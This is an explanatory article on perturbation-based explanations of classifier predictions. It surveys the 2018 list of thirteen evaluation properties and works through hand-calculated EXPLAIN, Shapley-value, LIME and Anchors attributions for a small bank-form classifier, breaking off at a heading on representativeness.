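# Properties of perturbation-based explanations for classifiers, and why they are hard to measure

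## Perturbation-based explanations and the thirteen properties proposed for them

A perturbation-based explanation shows which inputs mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning system. A program produces it by changing or hiding inputs and recording how the prediction changes. Many methods work this way, and they can give conflicting results for the same prediction, so users need a way to judge them. *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) proposed thirteen properties for this purpose, four for the methods and nine for the explanations they produce. Later surveys and a well-known textbook adopted the list. Most of the properties can be stated in a sentence but are hard to measure.

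A classifier takes the features of one case, which researchers call an instance, and returns a class, usually with a probability for each class. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and job status and return "will repay" with a probability of 0.80. Developers fit classifiers to past cases with known outcomes, and the kinds that predict best tend to be the hardest to follow. With a short decision tree, a person can trace the branches that led to one applicant's result. A person can't do this with a large neural network or with a random forest, which pools the votes of many trees.

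People want reasons for a single prediction because it affects them or they have to act on it. A refused applicant, for example, may want to contest the decision. *Organizational Learning Supported by Machine Learning Models Coupled with General Explanation Methods* (Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and Kljajić Borštnar) covers sales forecasting between companies, where decision-makers still rely mainly on their own judgement and a bare probability gives them little to weigh against it. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes a project on breast cancer recurrence in which oncologists found explanations of individual predictions useful and agreed with the weight given to each feature. Their agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the classifier, because an explanation can match a doctor's expectations and still misrepresent what the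 classifier did.

### Hiding a feature

Suppose the applicant with the 0.80 probability has a permanent job. To find out whether the job mattered, we would ideally run the classifier without that information, but most classifiers do not accept missing values. The program instead simulates a missing value by substituting each possible job status in turn and averaging the outputs, weighted by how common each status is in the data. If 60% of past applicants had permanent jobs, 30% had temporary ones and 10% had none, and the classifier returns 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20 for the three versions of this applicant, the average is 0.68. The permanent job therefore gets an attribution of 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12 in favour of repayment. A feature gets an attribution of zero if hiding it does not change the output.

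The value that replaces a hidden value is called the replacement value, or baseline, and there are many candidates. In lecture slides, Lee (2022) groups a large family of methods as "removal-based explanations", which all follow one recipe in which the designer chooses how to remove information and then how to summarise the resulting outputs. For images, one method removes a small region and fills it in from the neighbouring pixels, while another blurs it. Methods also differ in how they summarise the outputs. EXPLAIN hides one feature at a time. IME and SHAP estimate Shapley values, which are features' average contributions over all orders in which features can be revealed. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one instance.

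Perturbation-based methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they work with any classifier, unlike methods that follow gradients through a neural network. But replacing feature values can create cases that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The classifier's output may mean little on such an off-distribution input, which is unlike anything in the training data, but the attribution still depends on that output.

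### Explaining the classifier and explaining the world

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes neural networks that sorted photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling, and consistently classified people in neckties as not smiling. A correct explanation of one of these mistakes has to point to the necktie because the classifier relied on it, even though a necktie doesn't indicate whether someone is smiling.

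Robnik-Šikonja makes the same distinction. The true causes in a problem are usually unknown, except in artificial data where the designer specified every relationship, so in practice a method can only explain how a particular classifier reaches its predictions. The correctness of an explanation does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic ways to evaluate explanations, point out that a person who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the classifier or the explanation method is at fault. A sensible-looking explanation is ambiguous too, because a bad method can give plausible reasons in place of the ones a bad classifier actually used. In the necktie case, the pattern of errors was evidence that did not depend on any explanation, but users often have no such evidence.

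Robnik-Šikonja also reports that more accurate classifiers give better explanations. This is compatible with the independence of explanation and prediction because "better" here means closer to the real relationships in the data. An accurate classifier has usually learned more of those relationships, so a correct explanation of it will be closer to them. An explanation of an inaccurate classifier can be equally correct, but it will describe the classifier's errors.

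### The 2018 list

Many readers know the thirteen properties from the chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning. The definitions below are shortened from Molnar's, and most of the examples use the imaginary bank. The last column gives the kind of evidence needed to establish each property.

| Property | Definition | Example | How to establish it |
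|---|---|---|---|
| **Of methods** | | | |
| Expressive power | The form of explanation a method can produce | If-then rules, a decision tree, a weighted list of features | Method's description |
| Translucency | How far the method relies on the classifier's internals | None for perturbation methods; high for reading the weights of a linear model | Method's description |
| Portability | The range of classifiers the method works with | Perturbation methods work with any; some others only with recurrent neural networks | Method's description |
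| Algorithmic complexity | How much computation an explanation takes | Hiding every subset of 20 features takes about a million steps | Description; an experiment for actual running times |
| **Of explanations** | | | |
| Accuracy | How well the explanation predicts true outcomes on unseen data | A rule about income is right for 85 of 100 new applicants | Experiment with known outcomes |
| Fidelity | How well the explanation matches what the classifier does | The same rule gives the classifier's answer for 95 of the 100 | Experiment |
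| Consistency | How similar the explanations are across classifiers that predict alike | Income ranks first for a neural network and for a random forest | Experiment with several classifiers |
| Stability | How similar the explanations are for the same or nearly the same instance | Applicants ten euros of income apart get nearly equal attributions | Experiment |
| Comprehensibility | How well people understand the explanation | Loan officers who have read it can predict the classifier's next decision | People |
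| Certainty | Whether the explanation reflects the classifier's confidence, and its own | "Income: 0.12, give or take 0.03" | Description for whether it does; experiment for whether the figure is right |
| Degree of importance | How well the explanation reflects the importance of its parts | A rule with three conditions marks debt as the decisive one | Description for whether it does; experiment for whether the ranking is right |
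| Novelty | Whether the explanation shows that the instance lies far from the training data | A warning that no past applicant was over 80 | Description for whether it does; experiment for whether the warning is right |
| Representativeness | How many instances one explanation covers | The weights of a linear model cover every applicant; a Shapley value covers one | Description; a count over the data for rules |

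A practitioner can determine the four properties of methods, and usually representativeness, from a few hours of reading. These properties describe what kind of tool a method is, and often neither end of the scale is better. For example, a method with low translucency has less information to work with but is more portable. The other properties have to be tested by experiment, and the results determine whether anyone should believe the method's output.

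The most quoted warning in Molnar's chapter is "It's not clear for all these properties how to measure them correctly", and the chapter leaves working out the calculations as an open challenge. Molnar calls comprehensibility the elephant in the room and says it is hard to define, even harder to measure, dependent on the audience, and extremely important to get right. One can measure it by counting the features with a non-zero weight, or by testing whether people can predict the classifier's behaviour from the explanation. Counting is easy and involves no people, but it doesn't capture whether the features themselves make sense. A short explanation built on an elaborate transformation of income and debt may be harder to read than a longer one in plain terms.

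Molnar doubts that consistency is always desirable, because two classifiers can predict almost identically while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Correct explanations of the two would then have to differ, and high consistency would be a sign of error. So nobody can tell whether a high consistency score is good without knowing whether the classifiers work alike, which is roughly what the explanations were supposed to reveal. Molnar calls stability always desirable, except when a small change in the instance strongly changes the prediction. But stability alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that returned the same list of features for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

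### From rule sets to single predictions

Eight of the thirteen names are much older than the list. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed ways of turning a trained neural network into rules that people could read. Their worry was that networks would never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. The scheme they used to compare techniques became known by their initials as the ADT taxonomy, and Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended it. It has five dimensions, which El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, set out as follows:

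- the expressive power of the rules, such as plain if-then rules or fuzzy ones ("if income is high")
- translucency, meaning how far the technique goes into the network
- portability across network designs and training procedures
- the quality of the rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility
- the complexity of the extraction algorithm

The 2018 list spreads the four parts of quality out as separate properties. Stability, certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness are the additions.

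Perturbation methods also have a forerunner in this older work. The taxonomy calls a technique decompositional if it derives rules from each unit inside the network, pedagogical if it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and eclectic if it mixes the two approaches. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical technique that queries the network and grows a decision tree to imitate its answers. According to Duch in *Understanding the data*, TREPAN considered more than 1,000 cases before choosing each split, using the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik judged the trees by fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility, three of the four ADT measures of quality.

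Those measures suited trees and rule sets because both are themselves classifiers, so one can run them on test cases and count the results. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the usual calculations. Fidelity is the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the network return the same class, and accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test cases alike. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

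An attribution for one applicant cannot go through the same procedure. "Permanent job: 0.12" gives no prediction for the next applicant, so accuracy in the earlier sense does not apply to it. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore restrict accuracy to explanations that are themselves models, such as surrogate trees. Fidelity still applies, but it can no longer be measured by counting matching classes. For a surrogate, one can still compare outputs, at least near the instance. For a list of attributions, somebody has to define a match. It could mean that the attributions add up to the classifier's output, or that the output drops when the top-ranked features are removed. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

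In 1995, two very different rule sets counted as consistent if they classified the test cases the same way. The 2018 definition of consistency compares the explanations themselves, which is a much stricter requirement and the reason the Rashomon effect is a problem. Comprehensibility changed the least, with a count of features replacing a count of rules.

The additions mostly deal with problems that are absent or milder when a single rule set explains the whole network. A rule set covers all the instances at once, so the number of instances each explanation represents is not a concern. Neighbouring applicants usually fall under the same rule and so get the same explanation. A method that explains each instance separately can give neighbours different explanations, and if it samples at random, it can also give the same applicant different explanations on different runs. Novelty matters more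 too, because users will request explanations for unusual applicants as well as typical ones.

### Zhou's conflict between accuracy and fidelity

Researchers who followed the 1995 scheme tried to maximise all four measures of quality. Zhou showed that two of them can pull against each other. Write f_N(x) for the class that the network gives to case x, f_R(x) for the class that the rules give, and h(x) for the true class. Then, over a test set:

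fidelity = 1 − P( f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) )

accuracy = 1 − P( f_R(x) ≠ h(x) )

Adding one test case that the network gets wrong lowers accuracy or fidelity for any rule set. Accuracy falls if the rules copy the network's answer, and fidelity falls if they give the true class.

How much fidelity and accuracy conflict depends on how often the network errs. If the network classifies 90 of 100 test cases correctly, rules that always copy it have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Rules that are right on 95 cases must differ from the network on at least five, so their fidelity cannot exceed 95%. The two measures are equal when the network is perfect and close when it is good, which is why Molnar can write that a faithful explanation of an accurate classifier will also be accurate.

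The problem had already come up in practice with an algorithm that Zhou and colleagues had published a year earlier. Depending on its settings, the algorithm could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, and the evaluation scheme gave no grounds for choosing between them. Zhou argued that the field had mixed up two goals. Some people want an accurate and readable system and use the network as a tool for building one, so they should ignore fidelity. Others want to know how the network works and should ignore accuracy. For this second group, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign, because such rules no longer describe it. Zhou cites several research groups whose extracted rules did generalise better than the network, a result that is good only for people with the first goal.

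Zhou considered the first goal the main one. Perturbation-based explanations of single predictions serve the second, since the classifier stays in use and people want to know what it did. Fidelity is what matters for these explanations, while accuracy matters only when a surrogate will replace the classifier. This division is similar to the one between explaining the world and explaining the classifier, because the true outcome h(x) belongs to the world and is not used to calculate fidelity.

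### Consistency, stability and agreement

These three properties are easy to confuse because each compares one explanation with another. Suppose a random forest rejects Ana's loan application, and LIME ranks her income as the main reason.

- Someone runs LIME again on Ana and the same forest, and debts come out on top. That is poor **stability**. It would also be poor stability if debts came first for an applicant almost identical to Ana.
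- The bank trains a neural network that makes nearly the same decisions as the forest. LIME, applied to the network, ranks Ana's job status first. That is low **consistency**.
- SHAP, applied to Ana and the original forest, ranks her age first. That is low **agreement** between methods.

The remedies also differ. Poor stability between runs comes from random steps inside the method, and more sampling may fix it. Low consistency may not need fixing if the forest and the network work differently. Low agreement is the hardest for a practitioner to deal with, because LIME and SHAP define an attribution differently and each may be right by its own definition. The 2018 list omits agreement, although Dembinsky and colleagues give conflicting explanations of the same prediction as one of their main reasons for evaluating explanations.

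Other authors use these words differently. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" for repeated runs on an identical instance and "continuity" for similar instances. They trace their usage to the 1995 survey, which they read as requiring equivalent results under repetition. In Zhou's account, however, the repetition includes retraining the network. Stefanowski uses "identity" for identical instances and "stability" for similar ones. Consistency scores from two papers may therefore measure unrelated properties.

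### What later lists kept

Fidelity and some form of stability appear in nearly every list since 2018. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) covers only properties that can be written as a formula and sorts almost all of them into robustness (close to stability), fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity, which has no counterpart among the thirteen, means that a property such as fidelity has the same value for different groups of people. A bank's explanations would lack homogeneity if they were more faithful for men than for women.

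Dembinsky and colleagues reduced the field to seven properties and rejected several of those proposed in 2018. They classed expressive power as a description of format, and certainty and novelty as extra information that may accompany an explanation but does not bear on its quality. They dropped consistency across classifiers because they reject the assumption that classifiers with the same predictions must share the same reasoning. Dropping it is sound if the aim is to score a method. But comparing explanations across classifiers is still useful to someone who hopes to learn about the world from them, because a reason that appears in only one of several equally good classifiers is a weak basis for conclusions about borrowers.

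There are now many ways to calculate the properties. The same review found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups. A year later, Stefanowski still considers evaluation insufficient, and observes that explanations that do well on the usual measures are not always useful or correct. Part of the problem is that few test datasets have the expected explanations marked. According to Molnar, this is because real-world data contain no correct explanation to compare against, and only simulated data can supply something close to one.

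## Three explanation methods applied to one small classifier

A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how explanation methods can disagree even when none of them has made an error. It has four binary features, A1 to A4, and returns 1 when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3, and 0 otherwise. A4 never affects the output, and all 16 combinations of feature values are equally likely.

Suppose the classifier checks forms at a bank. A1 is 1 if the customer signed the form, A2 and A3 are the answers to the same yes-or-no question on two pages, and A4 is the colour of the ink. A form passes if it is signed and the two answers match. The instance (1,0,0,1) is a signed form with "no" on both pages, so it passes.

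### EXPLAIN

EXPLAIN, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced in 2008, hides each feature in turn, as in the example of the permanent job. For an instance x with output f(x):

attribution of A_i = f(x) − Σ P(A_i = a) · f(x with A_i set to a)

The sum runs over the possible values a. The form passes, so f(x) is 1. If the signature is hidden, half of the substituted forms are signed and pass, and the other half fail. The average is 0.5, so A1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Hiding one of the answers leaves an even chance of a match, so A2 and A3 also get 0.5. The ink colour never changes the output, so it gets 0.

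These attributions add up to 1.5, although the output can't exceed 1. There is no reason to add them, because each one measures the effect of removing one value while all the others stay in place, and here removing any one of three necessary values lowers the output by the same amount.

For a numeric feature such as income, Robnik-Šikonja's program first splits the range into intervals. It then substitutes the midpoint of each interval and weights the resulting output by the number of past cases in that interval.

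### Shapley values in IME and SHAP

The Interactions Method for Explanation (IME) hides every possible group of features, not only single features. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) starts from v, the average output when only some features are known and the rest take all their values equally often. For the signed form with matching answers, v is as follows.

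| Features known | v |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| A1 | 1/2 |
| A2 or A3 | 1/4 |
| A1 and one answer | 1/2 |
| Both answers | 1/2 |
| A1 and both answers | 1 |

The Shapley value averages a feature's effect on v over all orders of revealing the features. For n features,

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group that leaves out feature i. A4 changes nothing, so only the six orders of the other three features matter. Revealing A1 raises v by 1/4 if it comes first, by 1/4 if it comes second, and by 1/2 if it comes last. Each position is equally common, which gives (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/3.

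Revealing A2 adds nothing in the three orders where A3 is still unknown, because knowing one answer doesn't change the chance that the two match. It adds 1/4 in the one order where only A3 is known, and 1/2 in the two orders where A2 comes last. The average is (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 6 = 5/24, and A3 gets the same value. The attributions 1/3, 5/24, 5/24 and 0 add up to 3/4, which is this form's output minus the average output of 1/4.

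Štrumbelj and Kononenko also give a derivation that shows where 5/24 comes from. They give each group of features the part of the gap that no smaller group inside it accounts for, then split that part equally among the group's members. Here A1 alone accounts for 1/4, the pair A2 and A3 for 1/4, and all three together for the last 1/4. A1 therefore gets 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and A2 and A3 each get 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24.

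SHAP came later and rests on the same quantity. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked at explanations that consist of a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only such numbers that meet three conditions:

- the constant and the numbers add up to the classifier's output
- a feature that is absent gets 0
- if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, in every context, its number does not fall

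They call the first condition "local accuracy" and the last "consistency", but the 2018 list uses those names for different properties. IME and SHAP can still differ in practice, because IME replaces hidden values with all possible values equally often, while SHAP draws replacements from the data. In the bank example, both approaches give the same result.

### A linear surrogate in the style of LIME

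Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, whose surrogate is usually a linear formula. The program makes many altered copies of the instance. For each copy and each feature it records z_i = 1 if the copy keeps the original value and z_i = 0 if not. It runs the classifier on the copies and then finds the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − b0 − b1·z1 − b2·z2 − b3·z3 − b4·z4 )²

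The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the instance. The attributions are b1 to b4. LIME also caps the number of features in the formula, which matters little with only four features.

The fit is easy to do by hand if the copies include every combination of kept and changed values equally often, and if each change multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor. LIME's usual weight meets the second condition when the squared distance equals the number of changes. Under both conditions, each feature's coefficient is the weighted average output of the copies that keep the feature, minus the weighted average output of the copies that change it. Let p be the weighted share of copies that keep a given feature.

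A copy without a signature always fails. A copy with one passes if both answers are intact or both have changed, since two "yes" answers also match. The coefficient of A1 is therefore p² + (1−p)². Of the copies that keep A2, a share p² pass, because they must also keep the signature and A3. Of the copies that change A2, a share p(1−p) pass, because they must keep the signature and change A3. The coefficient of A2 is the difference, p(2p−1), and the coefficient of A3 is the same.

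Without local weighting, p is 1/2 and the attributions are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. If each changed feature halves a copy's weight, p is 2/3 and the attributions become 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 0. As the weight concentrates on copies with at most one change, the first three all approach 1. These limits give the same ranking as EXPLAIN's attributions but are twice as large, because EXPLAIN's averaging restores the original value half of the time. The user's choice of weighting therefore determines whether the answers look as important as the signature or completely unimportant.

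The surrogate also only approximates the classifier at the instance itself. With p = 2/3, it predicts 19/27, or about 0.70, for a form that the classifier scores as 1. Lundberg and Lee describe this as a weakness of LIME, because its weights are chosen by rule of thumb and do not guarantee that the attributions add up to the output.

### A form with two faults

The form (0,0,1,0) fails because it has no signature and its answers disagree. Hiding any single feature can fix at most one of these faults, so the output stays at 0 and EXPLAIN gives 0 to every feature. The same happens for every form with both faults, which is a quarter of all possible forms.

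Shapley values do reflect the faults because their calculation also includes cases where several features are unknown. The missing signature alone contributes −1/4, and so does the mismatch. But the average output is only 1/4, so the two faults together cannot lower it by 1/2, and the group of all three features gets a correction of +1/4. Dividing each contribution equally among the features involved gives A1 −1/4 + 1/12 = −1/6 and each answer −1/8 + 1/12 = −1/24.

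| Method | Signed, answers match (1,0,0,1) | Unsigned, answers differ (0,0,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values (IME, SHAP) | 1/3, 5/24, 5/24, 0 | −1/6, −1/24, −1/24, 0 |
| LIME-style, no local weighting | 1/2, 0, 0, 0 | −1/2, 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME-style, each change halves the weight | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9, 0 | −4/9, −1/9, −1/9, 0 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko motivated IME with an even smaller case. A person can work out the result of "1 OR 1" with either value hidden, so hiding one value at a time makes both look irrelevant. IME gives each value a contribution of 1/8.

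How often this matters in practice is less clear. Robnik-Šikonja reports that EXPLAIN and IME mostly produce similar explanations on real problems, because a trained classifier rarely relies on redundant features of equal strength, and suggests comparing them on a subsample and using the faster EXPLAIN if they agree. That reasoning doesn't cover the form with two faults. Its features don't duplicate each other, but it has two separate grounds for rejection, which makes one of them redundant. Weak loan applications often have this kind of redundancy.

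### Why the answers differ

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that each of 26 existing methods is defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the classifier to examine, and how to summarise the results. Any combination is possible, and they built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing these choices. EXPLAIN is not among the 26, but it fits the scheme. The table below applies several combinations to the signed form with matching answers, and A4 gets 0 in all of them.

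| Replacement for a hidden value | Summary | A1 | A2 and A3, each | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally often | Hide one feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | EXPLAIN |
| All values equally often | Reveal one feature | 1/4 | 0 | |
| All values equally often | Average over groups (Banzhaf value) | 5/16 | 3/16 | |
| All values equally often | Average over orders (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/24 | IME, SHAP |
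| The opposite value | Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 0 | LIME-style, no weighting |
| The opposite value | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | |
| Always 0 | Shapley value | 1 | 0 | SHAP with a baseline of zeros |

Covert and colleagues proved that a linear surrogate can reproduce all four of these summaries. Equal weights for all groups of features give the Banzhaf value, and other weights give the Shapley value or the effect of hiding or revealing one feature. Unweighted LIME and the Banzhaf row higher in the table use the same summary and differ only in the replacement value. LIME replaces each hidden answer with its opposite, so hiding both answers restores the match, and the answers get 0 instead of 3/16. Covert and colleagues argue that LIME on tabular data does not fully remove a feature, because the replacement still depends on the value it is supposed to hide.

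The last row shows a different problem. If 0 stands for "missing", hiding an answer that really is 0 changes nothing, so the signature gets all the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this kind of conflict "disagreement without error". Its example is the product of two numbers, both equal to 1. Each number gets half the credit when the pair is compared with (0,0), but the second gets all of it when the pair is compared with (1,0).

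Results also depend on whether EXPLAIN reports changes in probability, as above, or in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to the probability of its absence. They are infinite when a classifier returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so Robnik-Šikonja's program first moves the probabilities slightly away from these extremes.

When features are correlated, SHAP values also depend on how hidden values are filled in. Suppose the two answers matched on every past form. "Conditional" SHAP fills in hidden values that fit the known ones, so it never creates a mismatch, and it gives 1/2, 0 and 0 for the first three features. "Marginal" SHAP, also called interventional, draws hidden values without regard to the known ones, so it sometimes creates a mismatch, and it gives 5/12, 1/24 and 1/24. Covert and colleagues proved that only the conditional version is consistent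 with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data. But it is hard to estimate, and the SHAP software uses the marginal version by default. The marginal version also reflects the classifier's check that the answers match, which an auditor would want to know about even if no past form had failed it.

None of the results in these tables is a mistake, but they measure different things. EXPLAIN shows how far the output would move if one value were unknown. Shapley values divide the gap between this output and the average output. LIME finds the linear formula that best approximates the classifier nearby. Mistakes come from reading one measure as if it were another. For example, LIME's 0 for the two answers does not mean that the classifier ignored them.

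Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it divides up the whole gap and accounts for features that work together. That is a good argument if the aim is to describe everything the classifier used. For a customer who wants to know what to correct on the form with two faults, EXPLAIN's row of zeros is arguably more useful, because it correctly shows that no single change will help.

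### Expressive power: weights and rules

All the explanations so far are lists of weights, and no list of weights can express "the two answers match". IME's calculation attributes 1/4 to the pair, but the final list splits that quarter between its members and no longer shows the connection. LIME is also limited to the parts into which someone has divided the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro". LIME describes images by which patches are present, and no patch is responsible for the tint.

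Anchors, a later method from the group behind LIME, produces an if-then rule instead. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an early version, defines the precision of a rule as the share of cases satisfying it that get the same prediction as the instance:

precision = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule )

The method looks for a rule that has high precision, at least 0.95 by default, and applies to as many inputs as possible. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of inputs to which it applies, among rules that reach the precision threshold with a chosen probability. The definition includes a probability because the program can only estimate precision by sampling.

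For the signed form with matching answers, the rule "A1 = 1" has a precision of only 1/2, and no rule with two conditions does better. The anchor is therefore "A1 = 1 and A2 = 0 and A3 = 0", with a precision of 1. Unlike a list of weights, it shows that the three values together are enough to determine the result, but it doesn't rank them. It also covers only the case where both answers are "no", not matches in general. For the form with two faults, the anchor is just "A1 = 0". The rule "A2 = 0 and A3 = 1" is equally precise but covers fewer forms, so it isn't chosen, and the user never learns about the mismatch.

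This difference in form complicates every later comparison. To compare Anchors with attribution methods, *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) converts each condition into a weight equal to 1 minus the share of the data that satisfies it. On the signed form, the weights are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which happen to match EXPLAIN's. But each weight depends only on how often its condition holds, so two equally common conditions get the same weight, however differently the classifier uses them. If Anchors then scores badly on some metric, the conversion may be the cause.

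Even methods that work on the same words can define features differently. According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, while Anchors treats each occurrence as a separate feature. If a review contains "not" three times, the word counts as one feature in LIME and three in Anchors.

### Translucency and portability: the access a method needs

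Translucency describes how much access a method needs to the classifier, and that access determines the method's portability. The methods also need information from outside the classifier, which the 2018 definitions don't cover.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Other information | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | Outputs | How common each value is | Any |
| IME, 2009 version | Retraining on each group of features | Training data | Any that the user can retrain |
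| IME, 2010 version | Outputs | Possible values of each feature | Any |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | A sample of past cases | Any |
| TreeSHAP | Splits inside the trees | Past cases, in one of its two versions | Trees and tree ensembles |
| Linear SHAP | Weights | Average of each feature | Linear models |
| LIME | Outputs, usually probabilities | A division into parts and a way to alter them | Any |
| Anchors | Predicted classes | A way to generate similar cases | Any |

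The three SHAP variants show that translucency is a property of the algorithm, not of the kind of explanation it gives. KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate with the weights that yield Shapley values and needs only the model's outputs. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a formula that requires no sampling, in which the attribution of feature i is its weight times (x_i − the average of feature i). If a paper reports results for "SHAP" without naming the variant, readers can't tell which of these rows applies.

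The claim that these methods work with "any classifier" also has limits. The 2009 version of IME needed no replacement values, because it trained a new classifier for every group of features. It could work with any learning algorithm, but a bank that bought a finished classifier from a supplier could not use it. KernelSHAP requires a sample of past applicants, which the bank may not have even if the supplier does. Robnik-Šikonja's program directly supports classifiers from four R packages, and others need a short piece of connecting code.

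### Algorithmic complexity: counting calls to the classifier

The obvious measure of a perturbation method's computation is the number of times it runs the classifier. For one of the bank's forms, EXPLAIN needs five runs, one for the form itself and one for each changed feature. Exact Shapley values require averages for 16 groups of known features. Calculating each average separately takes 81 runs, but there are only 16 different forms, so a program that stores its results needs 16. Each additional two-valued feature adds one run to EXPLAIN but doubles the number needed for exact Shapley values, even with stored results. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features.

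IME avoids the doubling by sampling. To estimate the attribution of feature i, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random case y.
2. Build a mixed case that takes the instance's values for feature i and everything before it in the order, and y's values for the rest.
3. Build a second mixed case that is identical except that feature i has y's value.
4. Run the classifier on both and record the difference.

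The average difference approaches the Shapley value as the number of samples grows. Keeping the error below e takes about Z²σ²/e² samples, where σ² is the variance of the differences and Z depends on the desired confidence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that in the worst case (σ² = 1), an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are.

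For the signed form, σ² is 2/9 for A1 and about 1/3 for each answer, so A1 needs roughly 15,000 samples and each answer roughly 22,000. At two runs per sample, sampling takes nearly 120,000 runs to approximate numbers that 16 runs give exactly. As features are added, sampling soon needs fewer runs than exact calculation. Thirty two-valued features allow over a billion different inputs, while sampling needs at most about four million runs.

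In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko reported that IME, running on an ordinary laptop, took less than a minute for most of the larger datasets they tried, but more than an hour for one classifier with 279 features. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and around 10 minutes for an image-recognition network. The two LIME times differ mainly because the network takes longer to run than the random forest.

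#### When exact Shapley values are out of reach

Some classifiers have a structure that makes exact calculation fast. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T·L·D² for T trees with L leaves and depth D, so 100 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6 come to about 230,000 steps, regardless of the number of features. Researchers have since mapped out where such shortcuts can exist. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the conditional and marginal versions with a third that uses one fixed baseline, and their results depend on both the classifier and the version:

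- For single decision trees, linear regression and ensembles that add up their trees' numeric outputs, the marginal and fixed-baseline versions take polynomial time, which means that the cost grows manageably with size.
- For the same models, the conditional version is NP-hard when the distribution comes from a real dataset. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time.
- For ensembles whose trees vote on a class, and for neural networks, even the fixed-baseline version is intractable.

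Whether a forest's Shapley values are feasible to compute can depend on whether one explains its averaged score or its majority vote. The hardness results describe the worst case for large models, and they don't rule out an exact answer for a small network or one with a convenient structure. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) gives exact algorithms for tensor networks, a broader class of models also used to compress neural networks. For one chain-like type, parallel computation makes the calculation very fast. For ordinary neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact values.

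#### Cost at equal precision

A fair comparison of running times would hold precision constant, which is possible within IME. The default in Robnik-Šikonja's program is an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, which by the formula above takes at most about 1,540 samples per feature. That is about one-fortieth of the 65,000 needed with the earlier settings, so if a benchmark ran every method on its defaults, this difference in settings would look like a difference between methods. Lundberg and Lee's comparison was fair when they found that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than the older sampling approach for similar accuracy, since both estimate the same Shapley values.

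Different kinds of explanation have no common error to hold constant when comparing their speed. IME's error is the distance from an exact Shapley value. LIME's sampling error is the distance from the formula it would find with unlimited samples, and that formula changes with the weighting. For Anchors, the relevant error is in the estimated precision of a rule. An error of 0.01 in one can't be converted into an error in another, so "LIME is faster than Anchors" is true only for particular settings.

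Covert and colleagues describe methods that train a second model to produce explanations in a single step. These methods are slow to set up but then need very little computation per explanation, so whether they take less computation overall than LIME depends on how many explanations the bank wants.

### Representativeness: how many cases an explanation covers

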